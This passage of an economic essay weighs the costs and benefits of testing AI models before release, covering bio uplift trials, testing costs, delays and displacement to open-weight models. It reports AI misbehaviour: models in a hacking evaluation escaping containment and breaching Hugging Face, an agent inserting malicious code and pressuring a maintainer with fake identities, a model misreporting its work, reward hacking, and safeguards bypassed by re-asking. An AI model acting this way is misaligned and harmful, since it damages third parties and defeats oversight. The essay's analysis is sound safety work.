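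Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and tripling them would raise it to about 17. Righetti's estimate of biological risk used a gain of 10 percentage points as its hypothetical danger sign, which is close to a tripling of the odds. The trial would therefore have caught an effect of that size about two times in three, close to the sensitivity of 0.7 in the earlier invented example. The result doesn't quite rule out such an effect, because a 10-point gain would be a 2.5-fold increase and the confidence interval for the main measure extends to a 2.6-fold increase.

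These figures can go into the earlier formula, along with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, the usual scientific limit. With the other values unchanged, the trial has a net benefit of $148 million if "dangerous" means a tripling of the odds, but only $37 million if it means a doubling. A pass would lower the probability of danger from 5 percent to 1.5 percent in the first case and to 3.4 percent in the second.

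A developer also doesn't need a statistically significant result before acting. Scientists set a high bar for significance to avoid reporting effects that don't exist. The bar in the invented example was much lower, because safeguards were worth their cost once the probability of danger passed 6.25 percent. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives an 86 percent probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task. Most of that probability covers effects too small to be dangerous, but a developer could learn more by using the whole range of plausible effects to update its estimate of the danger than by reading "no significant difference".

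### Small trials and false alarms

Most laboratory trials have been far smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to carry out a common procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

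That apparently large effect could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of the four in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. That would be the false alarm rate for a developer who treated such a gap as a flag. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that trials of this kind will usually be too small for statistical power, and recommend using them to learn how AI helps people and where they get stuck. This is useful for designing safeguards but doesn't give a developer a clear rule for when to add them.

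Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections partly because, in its own small trials, the model helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They note that earlier studies of this type had only about 8 to 10 participants.

Claude Opus 4 was then among the models in the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit. That doesn't mean Anthropic acted on a false alarm, because Anthropic's trials measured planning while Active Site measured laboratory work, and the Active Site trial, though larger, could easily have missed a real effect. More than a year later, nobody can say whether the flag was correct, which is why developers can't calculate a false alarm rate from their own records.

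### What forecasters made of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12 percent of the novices to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters were closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent. The estimates of added harm in the previous section depend on the same kind of expert judgment, which in this case overstated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

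The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Although the result surprised most of them, the median among the 65 who answered again after learning it fell only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The forecasters expected to react more strongly to bad news. If a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, a fivefold uplift, their median forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. At $8.75 million a life and the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, the extra 0.4 percentage points amount to at least $3.5 billion in expected losses a year. The forecast covers everything that might happen in a world where AI is that helpful, including laboratory accidents, so this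 figure is not an estimate of H for any one model. But it suggests that a fivefold result would justify expensive safeguards.

The forecasters thought such a result unlikely. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. If they are right, a repeat would rarely flag a model, and the developer would usually pay for the trial and release the model as planned. But the same forecasters misjudged the first trial, and Parry and colleagues point out that AI has outpaced most near-term forecasts of benchmark scores.

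### A much larger effect on a computer

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with tasks done on a computer. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself slightly more than tripled. On three of the four benchmarks with scores from experts working without AI, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

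The study has weaknesses. Ten people did most of the written problems, some participants had experience getting good answers from AI, and a few found some of the questions online. On a virology design task, where everyone received the key scientific paper, AI gave no advantage. Still, the overall effect is too large for these problems to explain easily. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) discuss the study alongside two earlier ones, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant benefit from AI for planning biological attacks. They warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies.

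Where would-be attackers fail partly determines which result should change a decision. If most novices can already find a workable plan but can't carry it out, tripling their accuracy on paper adds little harm, and the laboratory trial is the better guide. That seems the more reasonable reading for the models of mid-2025.

The Active Site trial is a weaker guide to the models of late 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. Newer models gave more accurate advice. This would not help novices much if they failed only because they lacked practical skill. But if they failed partly because of bad advice, the trial's null result may no longer hold, and better scores on computer-based tests could now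 mean more success in the laboratory.

A more expensive response requires a higher probability of danger. A strong result on computer-based tasks could reasonably push a developer's estimate past the 6.25 percent that justified safeguards in the example. Withholding a model worth $5 billion would require a 50 percent probability, and a score on written problems is weak evidence that the danger is that likely. The computer-based result therefore seems strong enough to justify a new laboratory trial and safeguards that the developer can later remove, but not strong enough on its own to justify cancelling a release.

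### Why tests miss dangers

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, a problem evaluators call weak elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Everyone had received only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might practise for longer.

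More practice may not be the whole answer, because the participants who used AI most were not significantly better at growing cells, though this may be because people who struggle ask more questions. METR, which helped run the trial, also points out that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial before release can't include tools that don't exist yet, so even a perfect measurement on release day could understate what people will later do with the model.

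Another cause is that testers have little time with a model before its release. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick benchmarks that developers can apply to every model. If a trial shows more danger than the benchmarks suggested, the developer can strengthen its safeguards. This works only if the developer still controls the model and the harm in the meantime is tolerable, so it offers little protection against an open-weight model.

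Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score may not reflect what they would do in use.

### Why a second test adds less than the first

Adding more tests could reduce the number of dangerous models missed. Under the layered model of aviation security, two independent tests that each catch 70 percent of dangerous models would together catch 91 percent, and three would catch 97 percent. Bova and colleagues similarly assume that the results of new tests are independent of the results of old ones.

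Tests probably don't miss dangers independently, because testers who don't know how to draw out a model's abilities will probably underestimate it on every test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that this happens and every test misses the danger. Otherwise, each test has an 87.5 percent chance of catching it, and any misses are independent. One test still catches 70 percent of dangerous models, but further tests add much less than they would if all misses were independent.

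| Number of tests | Dangerous models caught if misses are independent | Caught if the tests share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 80% |

A second test can make the decision worse. In the earlier example, raising the sensitivity from 70 to 79 percent would be worth about $26 million. But if the developer acts on a flag from either test and the false alarms are independent, the false alarm rate rises from 10 to 19 percent, which adds $34 million in unnecessary safeguards. The developer would lose $8 million before paying for the test. If the misses were also independent, the developer would instead gain $29 million.

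METR observes that many benchmark scores appear to rise and fall together across subjects, so one good trial may be informative about dangers it did not test. For the same reason, a developer who already has several benchmark results will learn less from another benchmark than from a trial with people. The two kinds of test have some different weaknesses, as the gap between the laboratory and computer-based results shows.

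### Whether a flag changes the decision

In the earlier example, the developer acts on 80 percent of flags, but the test would still repay its cost if the developer acted on about a quarter of them. No public record shows how often developers act on flags. Companies may announce that a test led them to change a release, but they have good reason not to disclose that they ignored a warning.

The clearest recent case of a test stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, a few days or weeks before the planned launch, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done,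 and more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had earlier described the model as state of the art in several areas, including cybersecurity and science, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

These tests examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want, rather than dangerous capabilities. The case shows that a developer will give up a valuable release because of a test result, but it may be weak evidence of how developers respond to dangerous capabilities. Customers would soon have noticed a model that misled them and exceeded its instructions, so much of the harm from releasing it would have fallen on OpenAI. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer.

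Deadlines make it easier to ignore a warning. Bova and colleagues describe how a rushed developer might dismiss a warning as a false alarm, then run more tests to justify dismissing it. They also warn that a developer may report only how dangerous the model is with safeguards in place, which can make a capable model look safe even if the safeguards are immature.

Developers are more likely to act on a warning if they have prepared for it. METR argues that they should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since a good filter for dangerous biology requests probably takes months to develop. If the filter isn't ready when a trial shows it is needed, the developer has to delay the release or go ahead without it. Using the filter early also gives the developer time to stop it from blocking legitimate scientific questions, so acting on a false alarm does less harm.

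Even a developer that acts on a test result may not remove much of the danger. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is a reason to test the safeguards as well as the model, though it doesn't prove the safeguards failed. People may not mention every refusal, and only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had the stricter protections.

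### Harm before release

Some harm can occur before any release decision. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives three examples: someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own while the company used it internally. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires precautions long before anyone deploys a product.

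The added loss H excludes this harm because it covers only the harm that releasing the model would add. A developer who used the total harm instead would overvalue the test. If a fifth of the $10 billion loss in the earlier example would occur before release, H would be $8 billion, and the test's net benefit would fall from $120 million to about $75 million.

METR accepts that testing models before release can prevent many of the harms that outside users would cause, and considers it probably necessary. It wants developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before employees start using a model widely. An unfinished model might become more capable after an early test, so the developer would often have to pay for a second test before release.

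Theft is the hardest of the three to undo. Even if a company stops using a model internally, thieves can still steal the model's files until the company deletes them. They can then run the model without any of the company's filters. A test reduces that risk only if the result leads the company to tighten its security before a theft.

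## What testing costs

The worked example used invented costs of $2 million for a test, $50 million for the delay and $500 million for safeguards. The testing figure is close to what some real tests cost. The other two are harder to check because no budget includes the losses to people who have to wait for a model or whose requests are blocked by a filter.

Mueller and Stewart had the same difficulty with homeland security. The $75 billion in their audit covered only government spending, but they also gave a fuller account of how much more the country was paying in 2009 than before 9/11. Most of the indirect costs in that account have a rough counterpart in AI testing.

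| Added cost in 2009 | Amount | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by governments and companies | $85 billion | Building and running tests |
| Time that passengers lost to airport screening | $10 billion | Later releases |
| Road deaths among people who drove to avoid airport delays | $3 billion | Accidents during tests |
| Deadweight losses and lost consumer welfare | $30 billion | Useful requests refused, models withheld |
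| Terrorism insurance premiums | $4 billion | None |

Deadweight losses are benefits nobody gets because a tax or restriction has discouraged people from doing something they would otherwise have done. The indirect costs come to $47 billion, more than half the direct spending. Using the full $132 billion in the audit would raise every break-even rate by about three-quarters.

### Building a test

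The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting work with viruses, cost an estimated $0.4 million, or about $1,200 a question, according to METR. METR also gives a figure of $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, a laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from AI. That is about $12,000 for each of its 153 novices, but the total is less than the $2.9 million METR gives for the LAB-Bench benchmark.

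METR considers money a smaller obstacle than staff, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers can also share the bill. The Frontier Model Forum funded the trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Six developers splitting $1.9 million equally would pay about $320,000 each.

Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A second model could use the same laboratory and staff, but splitting the AI group to compare two models would leave fewer people using each, and the trial already had too few people to detect a doubling of the odds reliably.

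Benchmarks can be cheaper in the long run if they stay useful, because a developer can rerun them on every new model. But METR points out that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out danger. LAB-Bench would cost about $0.6 million a year if it stayed useful for five years, but $5.8 million a year if it lasted six months and its replacement cost as much. Running the Active Site trial twice a year would cost at most $3.8 million, and probably less, because the second trial could reuse the first one's design. Developers can still use a beaten benchmark to clear weaker models that score below the experts.

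Cyber tests can cost almost nothing to build. *SecProbe* (2026) describes AI agents that build test tasks for about $0.64 each in model fees, so a set of 353 would cost about $226. Running the whole set once on nine models, each with two agent set-ups, would cost about $5,000. That is roughly $280 for each combination of model and set-up, which is more than the cost of generating all the tasks.

The hardest cyber tests need software flaws that nobody has published. Canal told Axios that one serious flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 40, the number in BountyBench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. People who use the software also stay exposed for as long as the testers keep the flaw secret. One AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws by itself. That would save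 the purchase price, but it would mean giving a model internet access during a hacking test.

### Running it on one more model

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for running agent benchmarks. Running one model through a benchmark once costs from a few cents to about $9,500. The most expensive benchmark is PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 AI research papers. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for a public leaderboard cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times to measure the agents' reliability would have cost about $320,000.

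Testers need to repeat dangerous capability tests to find abilities that appear only occasionally, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will miss the ability nine times out of ten. Testers need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeated testing is affordable at the prices the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paid. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, on each attempt at a hacking task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 an attempt and a maximum below $60. At that average, 22 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $22,000.

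Finding the limit of a model's ability quickly becomes expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 50 percent would take about 650 million tokens, and each attempt would cost about $130. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A developer who caps the token budget low to save money will therefore miss some dangerous abilities.

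Testing takes time as well as money. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) describes an AISI test in which a model attacks a simulated network. One attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. Anthropic's more capable Mythos costs five times as much per token, so an equally long attempt would cost about $400. Running 22 ten-hour attempts one after another would take about nine days. Testers with enough access can run them in parallel, but outsiders sharing one capped access point may not be able to.

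The costs in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and defending computer systems, cover model fees and paid tools but exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. A thorough set of attempts costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a developer would hardly notice but a university group might not be able to afford. That difference probably explains why testers call compute prohibitively expensive. Thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

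Testers have shortened fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more while keeping almost the same ranking of models. For agent tasks, the Hugging Face article reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It suggests that sharing detailed results would save more, because developers, academics and auditors now often pay separately to run the same test on the same model.

### What governments spend

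DSIT (2025), the British department that funds AISI, planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise the American centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

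The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in 2026 that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests. Computing would cost less than $6 million. IFP expects tests to last "many years" before they need major updates, which would let the engineers who build them move on to other work. If biology benchmarks keep becoming obsolete within months, the engineers will have to keep building new ones.

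These budgets also pay for research, standards and diplomacy, so they overstate the cost of testing models before release. Even if the whole $84 million went to testing 20 models a year, the cost would be only about $4 million per model.

### What a two-week delay costs

The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter has 13 weeks. If a two-week delay to a new model cost a developer of that size a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, the loss would be

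$10 billion × 2/13 × 1/10 ≈ $150 million

The one-tenth figure is a guess that assumes most customers would keep paying for the older models. The cost of delay also grows with the company's revenue. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter was $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. At that level, the same delay would have cost about $88 million.

At $150 million, the delay costs about 80 times as much as the Active Site trial, and it would reduce the net benefit in the worked example from $120 million to $20 million. Holding a release for the trial's full eight weeks would cost about $600 million. A developer that wants to save money on testing will therefore cut the testers' time before it cuts their fees, and the testers who spoke to Axios described developers cutting their time. A test causes no delay if it finishes while the developer is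 still doing other work needed for the launch.

The $150 million is a poor measure of what the developer loses. Serving customers costs money, and OpenAI's gross margin in the first quarter was 39 percent, so the lost profit would be nearer $60 million. Some customers would buy two weeks later, but some of those who went to a competitor might never come back.

Lost revenue is an even worse measure of society's loss than of the developer's. When a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses, and the customer loses only the difference in quality. Revenue also leaves out some of the benefits users lose, because many people would pay far more for AI than they do, and many pay nothing.

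Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure those benefits by using online choice experiments to find out how much money US adults would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. People who give up a product also save its price, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, so this amount measures their benefit beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. The average was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The later figure comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million adult users. For 2024, Collis compares $97 billion of consumer surplus with about $7 billion of revenue, which means users got about 93 percent of the gains.

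Users keep their existing chatbots during a delay, so they lose only the improvement the new model would bring. Suppose one new model accounted for a tenth of the $26.50 increase between the two surveys. Delaying it by two weeks would cost each user about $1.20, and all 115 million users about $140 million. This loss is separate from the revenue figure, and the two are close only by coincidence. It could be many times larger or smaller, depending on the model's share of the increase.

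The survey figures are also uncertain. The median user wanted only $11.40 a month, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. The surveys asked about all chatbots at once, and part of the increase may have come from people finding more uses for the same models. They also covered only American consumers, so they leave out losses to businesses and to people in other countries. The $50 million in the worked example could easily be too low, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

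### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the benchmark, ExploitGym, as 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left its usual filters off to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

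The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took answers to the test from its database.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the models' activity as the most severe of its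 kind that the company had found.

OpenAI has not published a dollar figure for the damage. Some of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had to contain and investigate the attack. OpenAI paid for outside advisers, shut down the research model, and accepted tighter controls that slowed its research. It also paused some model work and delayed its next model, Astra. At the rate in the delay illustration, each week of delay would cost about $77 million in revenue, so the delay may well have been the largest cost to OpenAI.

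Other testers have had accidents too. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from the same month, in which AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

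The formula for the value of a test should include this risk as another cost, equal to the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. If one round of testing in 100 caused an accident costing $100 million, the expected cost would be $1 million a round, about half the price of the Active Site trial. If one round in ten did, it would be $10 million. Nobody knows the rate, and we can't estimate it from AISI's figure of 8 percent of attempts, because those attempts involved one unusual set-up and did no known damage.

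Only the accidents that testing adds should count as a cost of testing. OpenAI found that its agents had also learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings during training, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A model like that might have broken into something even if OpenAI had never run ExploitGym. But switching off the filters and setting a hacking task must make an accident more likely, so part of an accident's cost should be attributed to the test.

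Better containment would reduce the risk, but it could also make tests miss dangerous models more often. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access, while trying to keep the tests realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be in their hands.

### What a false alarm costs

Hugging Face's response to the breach shows how filters can hinder defenders. Its analysts wanted to use AI to investigate the attack, but the guardrails on commercial models led them to switch to a Chinese one, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. They ran it on their own machines, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports. Willison sees this as strong evidence that unequal access to models makes software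 harder to defend. The filters also get in the way of attackers, so they may still be worth having despite the time defenders lose.

Biologists face a similar problem when a model refuses a legitimate question. METR expects such refusals to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science. The loss is hard to value in money because much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the researcher, and a survey of what chatbot users would accept as compensation won't measure that benefit.

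Safeguards cost $500 million in the worked example, about 0.3 percent of the yearly consumer surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated. Safeguards that made every chatbot very slightly worse for a year could therefore cost that much. A narrow biology filter on one developer's model should cost ordinary users far less, and a filter that blocked most security work could cost more.

Holding back a whole model costs even more. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic may have acted on a false alarm or OpenAI may not have been cautious enough, and we can't tell which from similar scores.

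Some of the money would have been well spent even if the alarm had been false, because fixing flaws in critical software is useful regardless of who might have found them. But limiting access also had a downside. IFP notes that weeks after Mythos came out, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still couldn't use it.

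## Attackers who switch to another model or method

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, anyone could download a Chinese model with similar hacking capabilities. In the calculations so far, an attacker blocked by safeguards does no harm. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, now or later, the safeguards avert less harm than calculated.

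### The dispute over adaptive attackers

Risk analysts debated this problem for terrorism in 2010 and 2011. Ezell and colleagues defended the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the National Research Council had criticised. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as much as for natural disasters or engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences and change their plans.

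In the paper's main example, an attack on city A has a 30 percent chance of success and an attack on city B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on either city would kill a million people. The defender can either reduce that death toll to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect B alone. This saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both.

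But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't. Protecting B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting both now saves 576,000, so protecting both becomes the better plan. People who want to misuse AI can do this kind of research in a few minutes by seeing whether a model refuses a request.

In another of their examples, defending against type A attacks could make attackers more successful by pushing them to type B, even though 46 percent of past type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 percent of type B. Type A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the type B. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. Switching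 from A to B would therefore roughly double each group's success rate.

Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often real attackers adapt well enough to make the standard method misleading.

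Stewart and Mueller think such switching is uncommon. They cite Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and studied court documents in Spain and the United Kingdom. Kenney found that Islamist militants there planned poorly, made mistakes and had little capacity to learn. Court documents probably overrepresent the least competent militants, because they are more likely to be caught. Switching from one AI model to another also takes much less skill than changing a bomb plot, so this evidence is only modestly reassuring about AI.

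### A simple case of displacement and deterrence

When a target, tool or method is protected, attackers may switch to another, which is called displacement, or give up, which is called deterrence. Suppose ten groups a year attack the same building, each with a 50 percent chance of causing $100 million in damage, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. Guards then cut the chance of success to 10 percent, but attackers would have a 40 percent chance of doing the same damage at an unguarded building nearby.

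| How the ten groups respond | Expected loss | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| All attack the guarded building anyway | $100 million | $400 million |
| Five give up, five attack anyway | $50 million | $450 million |
| Five switch buildings, five attack anyway | $250 million | $250 million |
| All switch buildings | $400 million | $100 million |

If all ten groups switch, attacks on the guarded building stop. Anyone who looked only at that building's records would think the guards had averted $500 million in losses, five times the true figure. Stewart and Mueller's aviation study has a similar limitation, since it would count the cockpit door as a success even if the would-be hijacker bombed a train instead.

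The harm that remains after displacement depends on what attackers switch to. If a model refuses to help someone make a virus and that person uses a gun instead, the safeguards have still averted nearly all of the expected loss. If the person gets the same help from another model, the safeguards have averted almost none of it.

### How soon an open-weight model catches up

An open-weight model is the obvious substitute for a model that its developer protects with filters or access limits. The Chinese developer Z.ai added protections to its open-weight model GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those protections 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. They were writing for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro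 occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers just asked again.

In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Earlier in the year, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months on a different index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

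Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for the models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

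These lags depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. If the private tests measure real ability better, Raschka's figure of three months is too short.

The lag also depends on when the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files became public on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had first reached its score. By December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for Fable 5.1's safeguards, because an attacker had to wait that long for a substitute of similar general ability.

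### Adjusting the benefit for time

If H is the added loss over a full year, and attackers switch as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appears, then

loss averted by safeguards on one model ≈ H × (lag in months ÷ 12)

Safeguards avert a quarter of a year's loss if the substitute lags by three months, and a little over half if it lags by six to seven. At Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year for biological attacks, safeguards would avert $25 billion over a three-month lag. But nobody has measured the lag in the skills that such an attack would need, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. These figures also hold only if the safeguards stop every attacker until the substitute arrives.

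This adjustment can change whether a test has a net benefit. In the earlier example, a test had a net benefit of $120 million when H was $10 billion and the safeguards removed 80 percent of H and cost $500 million. The table treats H and the cost of the safeguards as totals for one year and keeps the other values unchanged. The last column assumes that the developer stops using and paying for the safeguards once an open-weight model catches up.

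| Lag | Added loss before attackers can switch | Net benefit if safeguards stay on all year | Net benefit if the developer drops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $10 billion | $120 million | $120 million |
| 6.5 months | $5.4 billion | $17 million | $41 million |
| 3 months | $2.5 billion | −$48 million | −$9 million |

The test breaks even at a lag of 5.6 months if the safeguards stay on, and at 3.6 months if the developer drops them when they stop being useful. Most of the remaining cost is the $50 million for delaying the release. If the developer dropped the safeguards at that point, a test that didn't delay the release would be worth $41 million even at a three-month lag.

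The formula may still overstate the benefit of the safeguards, because it assumes that attacks prevented during the lag never happen. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If everyone who would have attacked in the first three months waited for the open-weight model, the safeguards would only delay those attacks.

Some blocked attackers would probably lose interest. If a third of them waited and attacked later, a three-month lag would avert a sixth of a year's loss instead of a quarter. A third is about the share that Righetti expects to persist with laboratory work, but more might wait, since waiting is easier. Delayed attacks reduce the benefit less for ordinary cybercrime, because criminals who can attack every day don't necessarily make up for three lost months.

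### Using the months to prepare

Defenders can use the lag to reduce the harm that follows. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Preparation during the delay can avert more loss than the delay itself. If three months of preparation cut the harm in the following nine months by a fifth, the safeguards would avert 40 percent of a year's loss instead of 25 percent. If it cut that harm by half, they would avert more than 60 percent.

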